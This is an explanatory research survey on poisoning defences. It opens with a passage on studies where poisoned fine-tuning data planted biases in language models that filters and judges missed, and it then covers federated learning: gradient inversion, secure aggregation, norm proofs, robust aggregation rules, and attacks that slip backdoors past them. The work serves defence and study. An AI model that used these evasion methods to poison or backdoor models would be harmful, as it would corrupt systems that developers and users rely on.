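With only 50 questions, a ten-point gap can easily be due to chance, and most of the filters are hard to distinguish from random removal. Paraphrasing cut three of this model's four biases by at least half, but the fourth went up. Draganov and colleagues call even this effect marginal, which seems too harsh for this model. On the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing lowered all four biases, in most cases by less.

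The word-frequency filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. A similar judge, given the code book for a different attack that hid information in a code, removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Knowing the attack helps when a single example contains enough evidence to check, but it hardly helped here. Even the trained classifier, choosing among clean data and four kinds of poison, was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

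Unlike web pretraining data, the experiment's main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. This favors the attacker and puts outlier detectors at a disadvantage, because they look for a minority that differs from a clean majority. In a version with a trigger, half the data was clean and the bias still survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, but that test did not include the outlier detectors.

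The effect depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and a few hundred in a web corpus would probably do nothing. The researchers fine-tuned already trained models on short answers, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the bias. Their results show that someone who can supply most of a fine-tuning dataset can get a bias past filters built with detailed knowledge of the attack.

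### Which kinds of poison are detectable?

Detectors do best against poison with a distinctive mark that appears in many examples, such as a made-up word, a patch on mislabelled images, or a phrase that recurs beside unrelated pictures. Another example is the backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Its documents combine a repeated string with random characters, so a perplexity test and a word-frequency count should both rank them as unusual, but many clean pages would rank just as high.

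Poison that looks like a natural feature, uses an ordinary sentence structure or makes a plausible claim is much harder to detect. A judge with the relevant knowledge can still catch a false statement, but it can't check an opinion in the same way. The hardest case is an effect spread thinly over thousands of harmless examples. A developer might notice that such a dataset as a whole differs from a clean one but be unable to tell which examples to delete. For this reason, Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing whole datasets and auditing the finished model.

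All of these attacks are harder to detect when poisoned examples are rare. None of these studies tested a detector on a web-scale pretraining corpus, and the successes came from datasets in which poison was far more common than 250 documents in a billion. Those successes are good evidence that a developer can remove known kinds of poison from a modest dataset, but they don't show that the same detectors would find a new attack in a web crawl.

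## Why can a federated-learning server not inspect what its clients send?

The filters and detectors described so far all examine the training examples. In federated learning the examples stay on the client, so the server can't check whether a photograph has the right label, whether a sentence is true, or whether ten clients hold copies of the same text. The operator could ask each client to filter its own data, but an attacker who controls a client can skip that step. The server receives only an update, and many systems hide even that from the server, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

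### What an update gives away

Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs by computing $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. A client trains it on one private example and sends the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the error. If the error is $e^2/2$, where $e$ is the prediction minus the correct answer, the gradients for $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are $ex_1$, $ex_2$ and $e$. If the client sends 6, 10 and 2, anyone who receives these numbers can divide the first two by the third and recover the private inputs, 3 and 5. If the client had averaged the gradients of several examples, the division would give only a blend of their inputs.

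Larger networks rarely allow such a direct calculation, so an attacker has to guess. In gradient inversion, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, the attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the image until that gradient resembles the one the client sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla L(x),\, g\big)$$

Here $g$ is the client's gradient, $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient for the guessed image $x$, and $d$ measures the distance between them. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable images. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have since extended the attack to large batches, to updates collected over several rounds, and to language models, whose gradients may expose text.

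The danger now looks smaller for modern image models. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker in nearly every way. In most tests, the client trained on one image for one step, and the attacker knew the correct label. Of the current image classifiers they tested in standard form, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image. When the client trained on two images instead of one, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

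Most of these researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company, but they acknowledge the limits of their tests. They tried one target image per setting and excluded attackers who already have a good model of what the private images look like. They also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could break. Their results don't cover text models, such as McMahan and colleagues' leaky word-count model.

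Uncertainty about this risk has affected real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the national privacy authority concluded that the model parameters they exchanged might contain sensitive information that someone could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues argue that such decisions need better estimates of the risk for the model in question. These estimates also matter for poisoning, because an operator who can show that updates leak little has less reason to hide them from the server.

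### How secure aggregation hides an update

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, and Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a protocol that gives the server nothing else. Each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before sending it, and the masks cancel when the server adds the messages together. The protocol has five steps:

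1. Each client creates cryptographic keys and sends the public halves to the server, which passes them on to the other clients. Every pair of clients can now calculate the same secret number, which the server can't.
2. Each client also picks a private random number. It splits this number and one of its secret keys into shares and sends every other client an encrypted share of each. A set minimum number of clients can later combine their shares to recover either secret.
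3. Each pair of clients expands its common secret into a list of random-looking numbers, one for each parameter. One of the two adds this mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds a second mask made from its private number, then sends the result to the server.
4. The clients confirm which of them are still taking part. This step guards against a server that lies about who has dropped out.
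5. The remaining clients send the server the shares it needs to remove the leftover masks from the total.

The protocol needs steps 2 and 5 because phones lose their connection. If a client disappears after the others have added the masks they share with it, those masks do not cancel, so the others help the server reconstruct them. The second mask protects a client whose message arrives late. Without it, a server that had already reconstructed the client's shared masks could remove them from the message and read the update. Honest clients release shares for one kind of mask or the other, but never both for the same client.

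Leaving out the private masks, client $u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its update, $s_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with client $v$, and "mod $R$" means that the numbers wrap around at $R$, as hours do on a clock. Let $R$ be 100, and let clients A, B and C each send an update with a single number. The table gives two different sets of updates and masks:

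| Client | Moderate updates | Masks | One extreme update | Masks | Message in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +62 +35 | 1 | +62 +38 | 1 |
| B | 7 | −62 +81 | 1 | −62 +87 | 26 |
| C | 5 | −35 −81 | 14 | −38 −87 | 89 |

In the first case, A calculates 4 + 62 + 35 = 101, which wraps around to 1. The server adds 1, 26 and 89 to get 116, which wraps around to 16, the true total of 4, 7 and 5. In the second case, C contributes 14 of the 16, but the server receives the same three messages. Any three updates that add up to 16 fit these messages equally well, so the server could not tell the cases apart even with a more powerful computer or a better detector.

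Masking adds fairly little overhead. With about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client transmits 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. In a simulation with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed about 2 seconds of computing when no clients dropped out and 62 seconds when a tenth did. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each client shares masks with only some of the others, so the overhead grows much more slowly with the number of clients.

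Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what clients send. If the total is obviously wrong, the operator can discard it and repeat the round with different clients, but won't know which client was responsible. They add that a client could send double its real values, which would be hard to notice in a sum. They considered asking clients to prove that their updates were within range, but with the methods of the time, one such proof would have used more resources than the whole protocol.

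### Proving that a hidden update is small

Cheaper proofs arrived within a few years. In Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, clients use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about a hidden number is true and reveals nothing else about it. Each client first sends a commitment to its update, a kind of sealed envelope whose contents it can't change later. It then proves that the contents respect a limit $B$. The limit can apply to each number separately or to the overall size of the update $\Delta$, called its norm:

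$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \dots + \Delta_\ell^2} < B$$

The server can add the sealed updates together without opening them, so a client can't prove one update small and contribute another.

To choose $B$ without seeing any updates, the server can ask clients how large theirs are and set the limit at 1.5 times the median answer. A few clients who lie about their size barely change the median. These were the costs for an update of 262,000 numbers:

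| Cost per client in each round | Limit on every number | Limit on overall size |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proof on a fast machine | 154 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Making the proof on a slow machine | 477 seconds | 514 seconds |
| Data sent | 51 MB (48 times the plain update) | 75 MB (72 times) |

The server spent another 19 to 20 seconds checking each client's proof. For 1,000 clients, that would take about five and a half hours on one such machine, though the server can spread the work over many machines. Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, a model with a billion parameters would take a fast client about a week per round and require it to upload almost 200 GB each time.

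Spot checks cut the computing time. The server waits until the clients have committed to their updates, then asks for proofs about a random selection of the numbers. If a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its numbers, checking $m$ of them misses every violation with a probability of about $0.995^m$. About 3,700 checks bring that below one in 100 million. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, spot checks reduced the fast client's time from 154 to 9 seconds, but hardly changed the amount of data sent. They don't work for the limit on overall size, because a single unchecked number could be so large that the sum of squares wraps around to a small value.

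*EIFFeL* (2021) makes a different compromise. It can enforce any check the server can specify, and it removes updates that fail. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, it trained a digit classifier to normal accuracy at 2.4 seconds a round. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, *Armadillo*, 2025), so ten times as many clients would mean about a hundred times as much work for each.

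ACORN, by Bell and colleagues (2023), enforces the same kinds of limit as RoFL, and one version can remove cheating clients and finish the sum. With 1,000 clients, that version needs 9 to 13 message exchanges, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. Armadillo, by Ma and colleagues, needs three exchanges, but its clients do about 1.6 times as much computing. Ma and colleagues tested it on updates of up to about 16,000 numbers and consider large language models out of scope.

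Work in 2026 has continued to reduce the overhead or tighten the limit. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) attaches the proof directly to the encrypted update and avoids a separate proof for each number. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients can prove that their updates all have nearly the same norm, so none can outweigh another by being larger. Checks also have less overhead if clients split their updates between several servers, as in *PINE* (2023). But the servers' operators must not collude, and companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit as a partner.

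### A small update can still be malicious

All these size limits ignore direction. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a norm of 5, although they push the model in opposite directions. A limit therefore stops a client from overpowering the others but not from sending a harmful update of normal size.

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the size of client updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, 30 of whom took part in each round. Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30. A suitable limit prevented this. It also stopped a client that took part in every round from making the model read ordinary sevens as ones, because the honest clients had plenty of sevens and their updates kept correcting the error.

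The same persistent client did much better with European-style sevens, which have a bar through the stem. Few honest clients had any, so little in their updates counteracted the attack. After 75 rounds the model misread half of these sevens, even though every update stayed within the limit. A similar attack on rare aircraft pictures took 500 rounds. The attacker didn't need to manipulate the updates directly, since following the normal training procedure on mislabelled examples also worked. Proof that a client had followed the procedure would not expose this kind of attack.

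Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistence unlikely in a system that picks a few devices at random from a huge pool. Persistence is much easier in cross-silo learning, where, for example, ten hospitals may all take part in every round.

### Calculating on encrypted updates

A server that learned slightly more than the size of each update could look for clients that behave differently from the rest. Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key calculate one particular result from encrypted data and nothing more. The clients encrypt their models and give the server keys for a single number per layer of the network, the layer's projection onto the same layer of the current shared model:

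$$V = \frac{\langle W_{\text{client}},\, W_{\text{shared}} \rangle}{\lVert W_{\text{shared}} \rVert_2}$$

The angle brackets mean that the server multiplies the two layers number by number and adds the results, so a four-layer network gives the server four numbers per client. The server groups clients with similar numbers, discards the group whose members agree least with one another, and averages the remaining clients' models without decrypting any individual model.

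Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients, some of whom relabelled every zero as a four. When the data were very uneven and half the clients were malicious, the model trained with SRFed still recognised 70% of zeros. Models trained with the six other methods recognised almost none, although their overall accuracy stayed above 80%. SRFed also did better than the others on small colour photographs, but when the data were very uneven, its results got steadily worse as the share of attackers rose.

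Training the digit model took 28.7 hours, compared with 67.7 hours for ShieldFL, an earlier system that also checks encrypted updates. But 28.7 hours is still a long time for a small network and 20 clients. The server also discards one group in every round, even if all the clients are honest. This did little harm to the digit model, which was 98.9% accurate without attackers.

The projections leave out most of what is in a model. Suppose a layer of the shared model is (3, 4). A client that returns (3, 4) unchanged gets a projection of (9 + 16)/5 = 5, and a client that returns (7, 1) also gets (21 + 4)/5 = 5. Clients have the shared model, so an attacker can work out which changes do not affect the projection. Lu's experiments covered relabelled examples and random noise, but not attackers who adapt to the check. The argument for the check's robustness relies on the assumptions that most clients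 are honest and that malicious models differ noticeably from honest ones.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program that runs there. If clients trust that statement, they can send their encrypted updates to a sealed area on the server, where the program decrypts them, applies any check the operator chooses, and releases only the combined model.

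Checking updates inside a sealed area of a chip avoids most of the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed areas by measuring side effects such as timing. The check also still has to distinguish malicious updates from unusual honest ones, which is no easier than it would be if the server could see the updates.

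Sealed areas on the clients would solve a different problem by letting a phone prove that it ran the official training program unchanged. This would rule out model poisoning, but the phone still could not prove that its training examples were genuine. Someone who types false sentences into a keyboard or mislabels photographs before the program reads them would still produce a correctly computed update with a valid signature.

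### Clients without a history

A cross-device server usually can't check a suspicious update against the same client's earlier ones, because it has few or none. Suppose it picks 1,000 phones at random from a million in each of 1,000 rounds. Each phone takes part once on average, but about 37% never take part, another 37% take part exactly once, and only 8% take part three or more times. With 100 million phones, hardly any would take part twice.

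Secure aggregation prevents the server from building a history of a client's individual updates, even if the client returns often. A hospital may take part in 100 rounds under its own name, but the server sees only 100 totals that include the hospital's updates. RoFL can record that a client failed to prove its update was within the limit, which identifies attackers who exceed it, but an attacker who always stays within the limit has no failures on record.

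### One attacker, many clients

An attacker can weaken any limit that applies to each client separately by creating many fake participants, which is called a Sybil attack. If a round has $m$ equally weighted clients, each with an update of norm at most $B$, an attacker who controls $k$ of them can shift the average by up to $kB/m$. In Lycklama and colleagues' digit experiment, the attack on ordinary sevens almost always failed when the attacker controlled two of the 30 clients in each round, but succeeded more than half the time with eight.

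Registering clients' cryptographic keys prevents anyone from impersonating a registered client, but it doesn't show that two clients belong to different people. Bonawitz and colleagues require registration when the server itself might cheat, because a dishonest server could otherwise group a real client with fake ones and work out the real client's update. To show that clients are separate, an operator would need other evidence, such as a contract with each hospital or a check that each phone is a real device. Even then, one attacker can gain control of several real phones.

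FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, looks for fake clients by comparing the directions of clients' past updates. It adjusts the clients' weights accordingly, on the theory that clients working towards one goal will resemble each other more than honest clients do. But this requires visible updates and a history of them, and Lu notes that such rules can't be applied directly once the updates are encrypted.

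### Nothing clean to compare with

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the clients' updates, so the server can test the combined model. The test requires examples with known correct answers, and *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an aggregation server does not necessarily have any. A keyboard company could pay people to type examples, but a few hundred people would not cover the languages, slang and private subjects of millions of users.

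Lycklama and colleagues suggest that the server could still train on public examples to estimate how large a normal update should be. Estimating what a normal update should contain is harder, because the public examples may differ from every client's data. They are also likely to lack the rare cases that attackers can exploit most easily. The model that misreads European sevens would score well on a test set of ordinary ones, so the server would have no reason to suspect any client. Without reliable examples of its own, a server that can see individual updates has to judge each one mainly by comparing it with the others.

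## How do robust aggregation rules judge updates, and what does varied honest data do to them?

A robust aggregation rule replaces the weighted average of the clients' updates with a formula that limits how far a few bad updates can move the model. Most of these rules require the server to see each client's update individually, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### One client can choose the average

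Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one malicious client. Suppose the server computes $\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_n x_n$ from $n$ updates, and none of the weights is zero. If the last client knows the other updates and wants the result to be $U$, it can send

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i x_i\Big)$$

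and the server gets exactly $U$. With five equally weighted clients and honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −29.2.

Researchers call a client "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether it is malicious or broken. The term comes from older work on unreliable computer networks.

### Four rules

Let $x_{i,j}$ be the $j$-th number in client $i$'s update, and let $f$ of the $n$ clients be malicious. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

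$$g_j = \text{median}(x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{n,j})$$

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the largest and smallest values, a share $\beta$ at each end, and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median lies between two honest values or equals one. The trimmed mean also stays within the honest range if the malicious share is at most $\beta$, which the server has to guess. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules assuming that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the honest values lie close together, so any value in their range is a good answer.

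Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, looks at whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score:

$$\text{Krum} = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$. The server needs an estimate of $f$, and $n$ has to be greater than $2f+2$.

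Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent estimates of one true gradient $g$, and that their spread is small compared with its length. If each of $d$ parameters has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their guarantee requires

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert_2$$

where $\eta$ depends only on the numbers of clients. For 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 20, so a typical honest update may stray from the true gradient by at most 5% of the gradient's length. This gets harder to satisfy towards the end of training, when the gradient shrinks. Clients can reduce random variation by computing each update from more examples, but this doesn't reduce differences that exist because one client's data are unlike another's.

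Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and practitioners often prefer it to Krum because it performs better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, along with tighter bounds for Krum.

Norm bounding keeps every update but shrinks the long ones. In the form that *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes, with equal weights, the server computes

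$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i}{\max(1, \lVert x_i \rVert_2 / M)}$$

Norm bounding shortens any update longer than $M$ to length $M$, keeping its direction, and leaves other updates unchanged. The rule assumes that serious harm takes an unusually large update, but not that honest updates agree. The server also has to keep $M$ close to the size of an honest update. Lycklama and colleagues point out that honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a limit that was tight at the start becomes loose. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presents a backdoor attack that succeeds under a tight limit even when the attacker has few chances to take part. The paper still calls norm bounding necessary against extreme updates.

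### Similar clients and varied clients

Suppose the model has one parameter, and four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while an attacker sends −20. The mean falls to −3.16. The median and the trimmed mean, which drops one value at each end, are both 1.0, close to the honest mean of 1.05.

Now suppose that the honest clients have very different data and send −1, 0, 1 and 4. Their mean is 1. The attacker also sends −1, a value identical to that of an honest client. The table adds Krum, set to expect one attacker, and norm bounding, with $M$ at 1.5 times the median size:

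| Rule | Similar clients, attacker sends −20 | Varied clients, attacker sends −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mean (the target) | 1.05 | 1 |
| Plain mean | −3.16 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | −1 |
| Norm bounding | 0.51 | 0.1 |

In the varied case, the plain mean comes closest to the target. The median and the trimmed mean leave out the honest 4, which pulls the honest mean up to 1. Krum does worst because the two copies of −1 are each other's nearest neighbours and so get the lowest scores. Even without the attacker, the median and trimmed mean of the four honest values would be 0.5 instead of 1.

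### Two explanations for the same updates

A better formula could not solve this problem, for the same reason that no detector can tell from the pictures alone whether an attacker put hats on the cats. The server has received −1, −1, 0, 1 and 4. If an attacker sent one of the −1s, the correct result is 1, the average of the other four updates. If an attacker sent the 4, the correct result is −0.25. Any rule returns the same number in both cases because its inputs are the same, so it must be wrong by at least 0.625 in one of them.

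Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of clients that may be malicious, let $f_i(x)$ be honest client $i$'s error under model $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the average over the honest clients. Their measure of variety is $\zeta^2$, an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average:

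$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

For any training algorithm, there is then a set of clients within these limits for which the algorithm's output $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat{x}) - f^\star\big] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 \ge \Omega\!\left(\delta\zeta^2\right)$$

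Here $f^\star$ is the lowest error any model could reach, $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply each error curve bends, and $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". The clients in the proof have smooth, bowl-shaped error curves, the easiest kind to train on.

The proof compares two situations like those above. Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter, whose best value is 0 for 96 clients and 5 for the other four. Each client's error is half the squared distance from its best value. If all 100 are honest, a parameter of 0.2 gives the lowest average error. If the four are attackers pretending to have such data, the right answer is 0. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so in at least one case its answer is off by 0.1 or more, and the extra error is at least $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$. Here $\delta$ is 0.04, $\mu$ is 1, and a $\zeta^2$ of 1 covers the spread among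 clients. In general, the same argument gives an extra error of at least $\delta\zeta^2/(8\mu)$.

Doubling the malicious share doubles this minimum error, and doubling the distance between clients' gradients quadruples it. Training for longer or computing more gradients doesn't reduce it. Clients with similar data are much better off. Yin and colleagues show that, for them, the attackers' unavoidable influence shrinks as each client gets more examples.

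The theorem gives a worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around it. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, all the honest gradients approach zero as training finishes, so the honest updates increasingly agree and a malicious one stands out. The researchers proved that training such a model can reach the best result if the malicious share is small enough. In their tests, larger networks came closer to fitting all the honest data, and the researchers think that models can usually do so in practice. This seems optimistic for tasks in which honest people give different answers to the same question, such as predicting the next word in a message, because no single answer fits everyone.

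### Attackers who copy an honest client

The two-worlds argument suggests a simple attack, in which the malicious clients all send an exact copy of one honest client's update. The server can't filter out the copies without also filtering out the original, and they give that client several times its proper weight. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. In a separate experiment they used no attackers at all, but made some digits much rarer than others. The varied clients each had only a few kinds of digit:

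| Rule | Similar data, no attackers | Varied data, no attackers | Similar data, copying attack | Varied data, copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

When clients have similar data, an attacker who copies an honest client does almost no harm, because any client's update is representative of the others. With varied data, the same attack cut the accuracy of a model trained with Krum to 37.3%, while plain averaging lost almost no accuracy. The median and Krum also did badly on varied data without an attacker. Centred clipping, a relative of norm bounding, did well in both experiments. It limits how far each update may lie from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and shortens those beyond the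 limit instead of discarding them.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a fix for the other rules, called bucketing. The server randomly divides the clients into groups of $s$, averages the updates in each group, and applies the rule to the averages. The expected squared distance between these averages is smaller than that between single updates by a factor of $s$. With groups of two, the model trained with Krum reached 53.2% accuracy under the copying attack, and the model trained with the median reached 78.6%.

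But one attacker can spoil a group, so the malicious share can rise by the same factor of $s$. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping may not reduce the differences at all in some rounds, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. It recommends averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave consistently smaller errors in its tests.

### Many small changes

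Attackers can also exploit random variation when all the clients have similar data. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg had malicious clients shift many parameters slightly and consistently, while keeping each value within the normal spread of honest clients' values.

Such shifts add up because models have so many parameters. Suppose an update has $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ numbers, and each number varies across honest updates with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.001. Squared deviations add across parameters, so a typical honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$ from the honest average. A malicious update that shifts every number by half a standard deviation from that average lies only 0.5 away, closer than a typical honest update.

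Krum, which compares updates in pairs, also favors the malicious update. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2 = 2$, because both vary at random. The squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is only about $(1 + 0.5^2)\,d\sigma^2 = 1.25$. Krum is therefore likely to select the malicious update, which moves the model the full 0.5 in the attacker's direction. Plain averaging with 10 malicious clients among 50 would dilute the shift to 0.1. The attacker's shifts can also accumulate over rounds, while honest deviations mostly cancel because their directions vary. A norm limit would not stop the malicious updates, because they are normal in size.

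Experiments on small colour photographs were consistent with this. The model's accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, the attack cut that accuracy by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Under Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of the clients were malicious. Baruch and colleagues point out that a server still can't rely on plain averaging, because cruder attacks easily defeat it.

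Shifts of this kind can also plant a backdoor. In one test on the photographs, 81% to 95% of images with the trigger received the attacker's label under the robust rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging. But when the researchers changed the attack's settings in a test on digits, every image with the trigger received the attacker's label under plain averaging too.

Rules that check each parameter separately can miss changes that are "small in each coordinate but large in aggregate", as *SpectralKrum* (2025) puts it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the error of the median or trimmed mean can reach the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, while the best possible rules achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma$ now limits the spread of honest updates in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the malicious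 share. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 in the worst case. Some methods that check how parameters vary together need computing time proportional to $d^2$, or about a trillion units of work for the same model. Despite the median's worst-case error, Karimireddy and colleagues found that it often beat Krum in practice.

Krum has the opposite weakness, because its distances can hide a large change to one parameter. In the example above, moving a single number by 0.5, or 500 standard deviations, adds no more distance than moving every number by half a standard deviation. The median would discard that value, but Krum accepts or rejects an update as a whole. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one client's update unchanged, as Krum does, can guarantee protection for each parameter. Bulyan, a later rule, therefore selects updates with Krum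 and then applies a form of trimmed mean to them. It requires at least $4f+3$ clients, so fewer than a quarter may be malicious. Baruch and colleagues' attack still cut its accuracy by 52%.

### How the rules compare in benchmarks

Researchers have usually tested each defence against a few attacks of their own choosing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on digits and colour photographs, with similar and varied client data and two training methods, for 2,040 combinations in all. These are average accuracies under model poisoning when clients send an update after every training step:

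| Rule | Digits, similar data | Digits, varied data | Photos, similar data | Photos, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |
| All 17 defences and the plain mean, no attack | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |

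The median did best of the four rules on similar data. Norm bounding did best on varied data, which makes sense, since it is the only one of the four that doesn't require honest updates to resemble one another. Krum did worse than plain averaging on both varied datasets. Attackers don't explain all of the drop on varied photographs, because accuracy was already lower there without them. The rules did better on photographs when clients trained for several steps before sending an update, and the median then kept 71.0% on varied data.

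FLTrust does much better than the four rules because its server has a small clean dataset that resembles the clients' data. The server uses this dataset to compute its own update, then gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. The two-worlds argument no longer fully applies, because the server has information from outside the clients' updates. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for varied data.

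Bucketing with Krum had the lowest average of any defence on both datasets, perhaps because the larger malicious share outweighed the benefit of more similar updates. Centred clipping had handled the copying attack well but scored 46.8% on varied digits, no better than plain averaging, so a defence's success against one attack is evidently a poor guide to its performance against another.

The ranking changes again when attackers poison the training data instead of the update. These were mostly backdoor attacks. With similar digits, they succeeded 11.7% of the time under Krum, compared with 78.0% under norm bounding and 77.7% under plain averaging. With varied digits, their success rate under Krum rose to 39.0%, and Krum's accuracy on ordinary digits was 75.7%, compared with 94.7% for plain averaging. Norm bounding had good results against model poisoning but gave almost no protection against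 these backdoors.

Averaging over many attacks also overstates a defence's strength, since a real attacker would pick the attack that works best. The results also depend on each attack's settings. The benchmark's version of Baruch and colleagues' attack barely affected the photo classifier on similar data: average accuracy was 74.4% with the attack and 74.7% without. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula made the shifts too small for this dataset, and that an attacker would have to adjust them by hand.

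A newer comparison shows how much the best rule depends on the attack. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, trained a photo classifier with ten clients, three of them malicious, on varied data:

| Rule | Small hidden shifts | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
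| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The trimmed mean's failure under random noise seems to be due to its settings. Dropping three values at each end would have removed every extreme value the three attackers sent, so the rule must have dropped fewer. A server that underestimates the number of attackers would also drop too few values.

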